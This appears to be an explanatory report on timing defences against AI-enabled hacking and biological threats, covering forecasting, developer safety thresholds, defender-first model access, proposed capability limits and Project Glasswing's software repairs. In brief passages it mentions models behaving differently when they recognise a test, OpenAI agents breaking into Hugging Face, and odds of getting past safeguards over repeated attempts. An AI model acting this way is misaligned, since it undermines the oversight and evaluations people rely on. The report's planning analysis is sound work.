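Finishing early has costs. Masks take up storage space, staff need salaries, and the team will have used older AI than it could have had by waiting. Finishing late leaves people exposed. Suppose that a month late costs nine times as much as a month early, and that a planner is thinking of moving the finishing date back by a month. Let F be the chance that the capability will have arrived by the current finishing date. If it has, the extra month of exposure costs 9 units. If it hasn't, the planner saves 1 unit. Moving the date back pays only while

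9 × F < 1 × (1 − F)

which means while F is below 10%. The plan should therefore finish by the 10th percentile of arrival dates. In general, the best finishing date is the one at which

F = cost of a month early ÷ (cost of a month early + cost of a month late)

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come.

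| A month late costs | Finish by |
|---|---|
| The same as a month early | the median |
| 3 times as much | the 25th percentile |
| 9 times as much | the 10th percentile |
| 19 times as much | the 5th percentile |
| 99 times as much | the 1st percentile |

A planner who uses the rule can ignore most disagreements about AI. Two people whose median arrival dates are three and ten years away should choose the same finishing date if both see a 10% chance of arrival within a year. This is useful because the disagreements are very large. Rob Wiblin told 80,000 Hours listeners that estimates of AI's peak effect on the economy run from an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year to growth of more than 1,000% a year. However, early percentiles are harder to estimate than medians because forecasters rarely get to check them.

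The rule also assumes that each month of lateness does the same amount of harm, which is roughly true of software repairs. If a late defence is useless, the whole loss comes at once, and the planner has to multiply that loss by the chance that the capability arrives in the coming month, then compare the result with the harm of being a month early. When the loss is 200 times that harm, waiting another month is worthwhile only if the chance is below 0.5%.

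### A defence that is already behind

Suppose the median arrival date is 36 months away, the 10th percentile is 12 months away, and the defence has a lead time of 18 months. If the team plans for the median, it has 36 − 18 = 18 months of slack before it must start. If it plans for the 10th percentile, the slack is 12 − 18 = −6 months, so it should have started six months ago.

Work on the defence should still start today. If the chance that the capability has arrived rises evenly from 10% by month 12 to 50% by month 36, there is a 20% chance that it will arrive before the defence is ready in month 18. Delaying by another month would lose 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 units on average and save only 0.8.

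The team can also build a partial version first. A hospital network could disconnect its oldest machines from the internet and keep offline copies of patient records long before it finishes repairing all its software. Suppose the partial version takes six months and delays the full version from month 18 to month 21, and that the dangerous capability has a 5% chance of arriving before month 6.

| Plan | Nothing ready when the capability arrives | Only the partial version ready | Full version ready |
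|---|---|---|---|
| Full version only | 20% | – | 80% |
| Partial version first | 5% | 20% | 75% |

If the partial version prevents half as much harm as the full one, building it first provides 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 85% of full protection on average, compared with 80% otherwise. Building the partial version first is the better plan as long as it prevents more than a quarter as much harm as the full one.

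### Deadlines that move together

For a planner with several defences, an early arrival in one field is unlikely to be offset by a late one in another, because general progress in AI brings all the capabilities forward at once. Epoch AI finds that models' scores on mathematics and computer-use tests correlate closely with their scores on coding and hacking tests, perhaps because one underlying level of ability affects all of them.

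Suppose five defences each have a 10% chance of being late:

| | Dates unrelated | Dates move together exactly |
|---|---|---|
| At least one defence late | 41% | 10% |
| All five late | 0.001% | 10% |

The average number of late defences is the same in both columns. But if the arrival dates are unrelated, a government can keep one spare team to help whichever defence falls behind. If the dates move together, all five defences will need that team at once one time in ten. Toner's bad case, in which several new threats arrive within a few years, is an example of this. The real situation presumably falls between the two columns, since hacking is already well ahead of biology in practical use.

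Planners should therefore test a whole schedule against faster AI progress instead of adding a safety margin to each date separately. For the earlier team with three defences to build, the last column shows how the deadlines would move:

| Defence | Benefit | Months of work | Due in month | Due if AI progresses twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 12 | 30 | 15 |
| B | 60 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
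| C | 50 | 8 | 15 | 7.5 |

Working in deadline order prevented all 210 units of harm. If AI progresses twice as fast but the work takes just as long, the same order prevents none, because B is ready in month 6, C in month 14 and A in month 26, all after their new deadlines.

The team can do better by revising its plan as capabilities arrive. In month 3, three months early, attackers get the capability that B guards against, so the team can infer that the other dates have probably moved too. If it drops B immediately and starts on A, it finishes A in month 15, just in time, and saves 100.

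### How good the forecasts have been

Forecasters have recently expected dangerous capabilities to arrive later than they did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

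Most participants did not expect AI to do that until after 2030. The institute, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. The experts' higher risk estimate therefore already applied, and anyone who had scheduled a defence by their dates would have been about five years late.

The experts also considered the more direct danger of AI enabling half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They put the risk in that case at 1.25%, or 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. Those measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk, but only if they were working in time.

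Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI in general. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts were somewhat closer. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Someone who assumed that the leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done pretty well.

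| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
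| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (AI researchers) | about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster AI progress than most, but progress was even faster than Todd predicted. One reason was that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and continued on the new trend, while Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

A more bullish group did better. Epoch AI analysed predictions about 2025 from 421 people, half of whom expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They slightly overestimated the score on one programming test. But they expected 62% on Cybench, a set of professional hacking problems, and the best model scored 82%. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and similar risks to "high", which it did. Even these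 forecasters underestimated progress in hacking and biology, the two fields that matter most for defences. Some had expected developers to be reluctant to report high scores in those fields.

These misses are less independent than they look. They come from the same short period, and many happened because fast progress unexpectedly continued. If progress slowed, many forecasts would probably be too early at the same time.

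By contrast, forecasters overestimated what novices would do with AI in one laboratory trial. Active Site, a nonprofit, had 153 novices attempt work involved in reconstructing a virus, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Beforehand, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Their median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, which was not significantly different from the 6.6% of novices without AI. The virologists' forecast was the least accurate, at 40%.

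After seeing the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected only 7% of AI-assisted novices to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The models have improved so fast since mid-2025 that those figures could easily be too low.

Forecasts of a danger can also turn out wrong because people acted on them. IFP gives the example of John F. Kennedy, who warned as a senator in 1960 that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have a nuclear capability by the end of 1964. Only France and China developed nuclear weapons in those years, and four more countries have done so since. IFP credits this limited spread to decades of work by the United States and its allies.

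A planner should estimate separately when models will have a capability and how long people will then need to turn it into harm. Recent experience suggests moving the capability date earlier, but in biology, turning a capability into harm may take longer than experts fear. If company leaders' predictions usually come true on time or up to a year late, planners can reasonably use their dates as an early percentile for the capability's arrival, but not as the median. AI may help with these estimates. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on traditional questions, though "what if" questions remain a challenge.

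### Triggers instead of dates

Planners can also avoid forecasting the date by agreeing in advance on a trigger, an observation that will set off a prepared measure. AI developers already use triggers in their safety frameworks, which list capability thresholds and the protections each one requires. Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have followed.

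The top two levels in OpenAI's framework are High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when someone gives it only a general goal. OpenAI has publicly warned of three crossings:

| Threshold | First warning | Release of the model | Warning time |
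|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology | June 2025 | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | about 1 month |
| High, cybersecurity | December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | about 2 months |
| Critical, cybersecurity | 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 27 days |

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) covers the first two warnings. The second came after the score of OpenAI's best model on a hacking exercise rose from 27% to 76% in about three months. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level, but applied that level's safeguards as a precaution.

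The third warning led to the most action. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. By then OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse forbidden hacking requests, and it refused 91.5% of them in a test of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

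OpenAI was right to act before it was sure. If failing to respond does nine times as much harm as responding needlessly, a developer should respond once it sees more than a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. This is the percentile rule applied to uncertain evidence instead of an uncertain date.

### Where triggers fail

A trigger works only if somebody notices it in time. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later. The harm itself was the trigger that led the company to pause some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

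Some thresholds are hard to observe. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. One test in Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. If progress in an ordinary year is equivalent to a 9-fold increase in training resources, progress in a year at double the pace is equivalent to about an 81-fold increase. Anthropic can declare the threshold crossed when it expects a doubling, but if it waits to observe one, much of the faster progress will already have happened. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes any threshold based on tests less reliable.

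Developers may also have reasons not to declare that a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that it would pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. Anthropic dropped this provision in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one company would let less careful competitors take the lead, and that the severe consequences of declaring a threshold crossed had given it an incentive not to do so. Williams and Freund worried that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they had already doubted that it would pause. People planning defences outside the company probably benefit more from an honest announcement that a threshold has been crossed than from a promise to pause that discourages the company from making one.

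The most serious weakness is that the warning period may be shorter than the time defenders need to prepare. OpenAI's public warnings came one or two months before release. If open-weight models remain about six months behind at hacking, a downloadable equivalent of Astra would appear around March 2027, about seven months after the August warning. The hospital network that needs nine months to repair its software would finish about two months too late, even if it had started on the day of the warning.

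Outside organisations have also not agreed to do anything when a developer declares that a threshold has been crossed. IFP suggests that early signs of dangerous biological abilities in new models could trigger a build-up of protective equipment and wastewater monitoring for new pathogens. OpenAI declared that its High biology threshold had been crossed in July 2025. Eleven months later, the US military's health agency was still asking suppliers about storing disposable masks. Even with an agreement, making tens of millions of respirators could take longer than the warning period.

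### What can wait for a trigger

A defence can wait for a trigger if the remaining work can be finished within the warning time. Restricting access to a model, monitoring its users more closely and sending out a finished software update are quick enough to wait. Manufacturing respirators, running long safety trials of far-UVC lamps, repairing hospital software and negotiating treaties take too long, so they have to start without waiting for a trigger.

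Many defences have a slow part that can start now and a fast part that can wait:

| Defence | Start now | Leave for the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators | make them, check the fit and store them near workers | hand them out |
| Glycol vapour | test it in real rooms and write the guidebook | convert buildings |
| Hospital software | repair it and practise working offline | disconnect the machines still unrepaired |
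| Limits on access to AI models | build customer checks and monitoring | narrow access |

This division also limits the harm from a false alarm. Handing out respirators too early wastes some effort, but the masks will still be usable later. Disconnecting hospital machines is more disruptive, so the trigger for it needs stronger evidence or a quick way to reverse the decision.

A trigger might go off too late or never, so the planner should also set a latest start date. If the 10th percentile of the forecast arrival date is 12 months away, a defence that takes six months should start when the trigger goes off or in month 6, whichever comes first. If new evidence moves the 10th percentile to month 9, the latest start moves to month 3.

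## Ways to bring defences forward or hold capabilities back

The hospital network that needed nine months to repair its software finished four months late. Its managers could have looked for a faster way to repair it, or asked for better AI than the attackers had. Governments and AI companies could also have held back the dangerous capability. These options differ in how much time they gain and how many people have to agree to them.

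### Getting a protective tool into use sooner

Forethought identifies four ways to bring a protective AI tool forward. One is to supply data and tests for the task, because developers can train a model quickly on work that a computer can grade. For a tool that helps officials avoid serious mistakes, for example, somebody could collect records of past mistakes. Supplying good tests can take effort. In forecasting, a model's training data usually includes how last year's events turned out, so asking it to predict them mostly tests its memory. In a Forethought podcast, Vaintrob suggests using dated records of obscure events, such as developments in one small town. A university or charity could do this work without anyone's permission, and a prize for the best test might achieve more than collecting the data directly.

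A team can also improve an existing model's performance on one task by training it further or by building scaffolding, the software that gives a model instructions, tools and checks. Vaintrob recalls a 2023 estimate by Epoch AI that such work could improve performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computation. If a normal year of AI progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in training computation, the team would get the improvement about 9 to 19 months sooner than by waiting for a better general model. Developers now do much of this work before they release a model, so an outside team can expect a smaller gain.

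As AI takes over research, progress in a field will depend increasingly on how much computing power it gets, and mainly AI companies and governments have enough to make a large difference. Giving more computing power to defensive research could save more time than any other measure where many AI systems can work in parallel, though not where the research depends on long trials.

The remaining obstacles have little to do with AI itself. Vaintrob thinks AI can often do a task months before anyone has a usable tool for it. A good model may not meet a department's privacy rules, or officials may not trust it. A better interface or a secure version can remove that delay. Governments can also create demand. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests grants, prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to pay for a tool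 if someone builds one that meets a set standard.

For the hospitals, this last kind of work looks most promising. They could already buy AI that helped write repairs, but they still had to test each repair on old equipment and find a time to install it. A shared testing laboratory might have saved them more time than a better model.

### Giving defenders the model first

Defender-first access means giving defenders a new model before the public gets it, or giving them a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic has done both. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, and in June it launched two versions of a later model, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model of the same class that it had made safe for general use. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with added limits on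 what users could do.

Anthropic kept this arrangement when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to its announcement, they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A security team may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real and to check that the repair stops it, but a request for one from an ordinary account looks the same as a criminal's.

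Defenders keep this advantage until attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. OpenAI calls this period the "defenders window", a term from its president, Greg Brockman. After Mythos Preview, it lasted about five months. Safeguards on the public version are also imperfect. In OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra, the failure rate was 8.5%. If each attempt to get round the safeguards had that chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker making ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time, unless the company noticed and closed the account.

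Biology safeguards can obstruct defensive work, because a vaccine researcher may have to ask about exactly the features that make a virus dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced the number of harmless requests they blocked. Biomedical organisations can also apply for access to Mythos, which gives such researchers another way to work. But a few months' head start helps less in biology, where most of the lead time is physical work.

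A model under restricted access can still leak. An organisation that uses Mythos over the internet doesn't hold the weights, so Anthropic can shut down a stolen account. Nobody could withdraw stolen weights, so the developer's own security is the greater concern. In late 2026 Anthropic moved more staff to security and monitoring and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). No incident had prompted the work, and many of the issues may have been minor. Even so, with that many issues to fix, a developer probably can't take its own security for granted.

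Another risk is an insider at an approved organisation. Suppose 100 organisations each give 20 employees access, and one person in a thousand would misuse it. The chance that at least one of the 2,000 would do so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The developer therefore has to monitor what these employees do with their access, as well as vet the organisations.

There is less evidence on whether these programmes favour large firms, but they probably do. A bank has lawyers to complete the application and engineers to act on the results, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used library may have neither. Large firms can partly offset this imbalance by repairing software that everyone shares. Developers could also choose partners by how many people depend on their code, and pay for the help that small projects need.

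Governments want early access too. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the arrangement quickly became less voluntary. Although the order disclaims any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

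Thirty days is long enough to test a model and warn the operators of power grids and hospitals, but far too short for a nine-month repair. It is also unclear whether anyone uses the time for defence. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The June withdrawal took the models away from everyone, including any defenders using them.

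### Limits on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies could loosen the limits as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

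This would reverse the usual order by making the capability wait for the defence, at least for the dangers that the required safeguards covered. Those safeguards might not cover hospital software at all, because the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do.

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and

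perplexity = e^loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that surprising new abilities mainly come from better prediction, so developers could use perplexity to anticipate them before anyone knows what to test for. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69, which is a perplexity of 2. Developers would agree not to pass a perplexity limit until they had met a specific goal, such as developing a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

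Loss per token is a poor way to compare companies' models, because companies divide text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77, so the second looks much better. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would fix this.

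Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but said that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not measure the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for doing tasks well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A limit on loss would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

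A company could also game a limit on perplexity. In a simple example from the AI Futures Project, a developer trains a model never to use the letter Z. The model would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect subtler ones. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If somebody stole those methods, or if the limit were lifted, AI could quickly become as capable as it would have been without the limit. They still think the limit would be better than nothing if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

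Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% range of 35 to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, a capability 12 months away would take about 23 months (12/0.52) to arrive under a limit, with a range of 16 to 34. This is probably an upper estimate, since companies would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover.

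A general limit also slows the AI that defenders use. Suppose the deadline is 12 months away and a defence needs 8 months of thinking work and 6 months of physical work. Slack is 12 − 8 − 6 = −2 months. If the limit doubled both the time to the deadline and the time for thinking work, slack would be 24 − 16 − 6 = +2 months. The gain of 4 months equals the original time to the deadline minus the original thinking time (12 − 8). The real gain could be larger, because slower progress doesn't make today's models worse. A general limit helps most when most of the work is physical, as with respirators.

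Forethought would apply a narrower limit, under which an international project would control only large training runs aimed at AI that can automate AI research or help make weapons such as engineered pathogens. Companies could keep developing everything else. This would leave most defensive tools unrestricted, but nobody has clearly defined how capable at AI research a model must be to fall under the limit, and outsiders might be able to turn a permitted model into a prohibited one with further training.

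*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable but supports laws that slow it. Anthropic has begun to slow down without an agreement. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. The Straits Times contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the offer inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude would reach a critical level. A 14-day wait would then add 84 days in total, and a 60- to 90-day wait would add roughly 12 to 18 months.

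Congress could make limits compulsory. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major bills, none yet law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not begin until mid-2028 even if it passed in January 2027. That would be too late for the current hacking models, but perhaps not for their successors.

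### Acting alone and acting together

A dangerous capability arrives when the first developer builds it, so a delay by one developer gains only the time until the next one catches up. Suppose three developers are on course to reach a capability in different months:

| | No delay | A alone waits 6 months | All wait 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Month 10 | Month 16 | Month 16 |
| Developer B | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
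| Developer C | Month 13 | Month 13 | Month 19 |
| First arrival | Month 10 | Month 12 | Month 16 |

If A waits six months, the dangerous capability arrives only two months later, and A loses its lead. If B alone waited, the arrival date would not change. A defensive tool also arrives when the first team builds it, but this helps the planner, because adding a team can only bring the date forward. Forethought therefore considers speeding up defences easier than slowing down dangerous capabilities. Speeding up is also more cooperative, since few people object to a better disease-monitoring system, while a delay loses somebody money or denies them a technology they wanted.

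The contrast is weaker for defences that many people have to install, such as a repair that one team can write but thousands of hospitals have to accept. Acting alone can also do more than the table suggests if competitors copy the example, which Amodei believes happens because talented staff choose employers partly for their safety practices. But Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If six weeks is a large sacrifice for one company, the delays of a year or more that some physical defences need will almost certainly require an agreement or a law.

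### Side effects of defensive tools

Some critics worry that building defensive applications speeds up AI in general and so brings every deadline closer. Forethought thinks the effect depends on the tool. An AI negotiator is far from the core of AI research. It might attract investment to AI, but it would also draw skilled people away from building more powerful models, so the net effect is probably tiny. By contrast, a tool that automates safety research may also help automate capabilities research, and the effect of such tools can be large. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

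A planner can count this against a tool's benefits. If the tool brings one defence forward by six months and every deadline forward by one month, that defence gains five months of slack but each of the others loses one. This may well be worthwhile with three other defences, but probably isn't with 20, unless the first is much more valuable than the rest.

The other objection is that most defensive tools are dual-use, meaning they can also serve an attacker. This is plainly true of AI that finds software flaws and of datasets on dangerous viruses. Forethought warns that even tools for cooperation could help a small clique take and keep power. A tool for making binding commitments could also make an extortionist's threats more credible.

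Dual-use tools differ in how much they help each side. A program that translates C into Rust helps an attacker very little, and a respirator only protects him. Some tools do good even when an opponent uses them. Forethought gives the example of AI that finds agreements benefiting both the United States and a rival, a tool the United States should be glad for the rival to have.

Flaw-finding AI is a harder case, and the one where timing matters most. If attackers will have an equivalent within six months, building one for defenders now adds little to the danger, provided access is restricted and defenders use the time to fix the flaws it finds. If attackers would otherwise have to wait five years, the same project could create the threat it was meant to stop. The objection is therefore strongest against the neglected tools that funders can bring forward the most, because attackers might not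 otherwise get those soon. Before paying for one, a funder should ask what an attacker could do with it and whether its builders can control who uses it.

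## Software security

The deadline for defensive preparation in software passed in September 2026, when attackers became able to download a model that builds exploits. Some defenders had been working with a similar model since April, so software is the first field in which planners can compare the theory of a head start with what defenders did with one.

### From discovery to attack

Somebody first has to find a flaw, and AI has made this much faster. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

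The finder then confirms the flaw and reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write a repair. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), serious flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found took two weeks on average to repair, though that average presumably excludes flaws not yet repaired. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a repair comes out, so that users have time to update.

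The repair also has to reach a version that people can install. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses "backport gaps", where maintainers have fixed the main copy of the code but not a released version. Anyone can read the main copy of an open-source program, so attackers may see the repair before users can get it.

Installing patches takes longer still. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to be using, which organisations have the most reason to fix quickly.

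Estimates of how soon attacks begin differ widely. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws that the security company tracked on its users' servers. Heaton's *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (2026) examines 1,656 flaws in a catalogue of confirmed attacks kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

| Time after publication | CrowdSec: first attack seen | Heaton: attack confirmed |
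|---|---|---|
| Within a day (Heaton: same day or earlier) | 36% | 13% |
| Within 30 days | 85% | 30% |
| More than a year | not given | 47% |

Confirmation can come long after the first attack, which partly explains Heaton's long median of 272 days. CrowdSec's figures start in late 2024, so they leave out flaws that attackers took many years to use. CrowdSec's figures are the safer guide for setting a deadline. If attackers start using a flaw within 30 days and an organisation takes the median 87 days to install the repair, it is exposed for at least 57 days.

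Attackers never use most security flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400. The share could still rise, since attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

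Defenders can choose which flaws to repair first. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, find that attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. They advise ranking flaws by how likely an attack is, how exposed the system is and how far the damage could spread.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge showed in 2025 that AI could both find and repair software flaws. In the final that August, systems built by seven teams searched 54 million lines of code without human help. DARPA had planted 70 flaws, and together the systems found 54 (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA hadn't planted and supplied repairs for 11.

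A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. But DARPA had prepared tests that showed whether a repair worked and whether the program still functioned. Many real projects have much weaker tests, so a maintainer has to check more of the work by hand.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later.

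The early partners' head start lasted a little over five months, until GLM-5.3 was openly available.

In the first month, most partners each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws, and all partners together found more than 10,000. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

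Outsiders can't check most of what the partners found in their own products, but Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with running totals from its separate scan of open-source software. The May figures for reports and repairs below come from the Cloud Security Alliance.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
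| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 | 3 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had repaired doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for repair tripled.

A lower count of repairs has circulated more widely. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck that found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. The 629 figure is the better measure of repairs. Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own software.

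VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the result "a staggering failure". VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen points out. Its strongest evidence is that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November, while Anthropic found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws. VulnCheck also doubts that the flaws are much use to attackers, because it knows of attacks on only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This is weaker evidence, because attacks would also be rare if the programme were succeeding and maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers learned about them.

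Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without seeing the details. Anthropic withholds the details of each flaw until the flaw's disclosure period ends, but lists a coded fingerprint of the finding in the ledger so outsiders can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed the record. This partly answers the objection, but for now outsiders still have to take most of the findings on trust.

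### Why repairs fell behind
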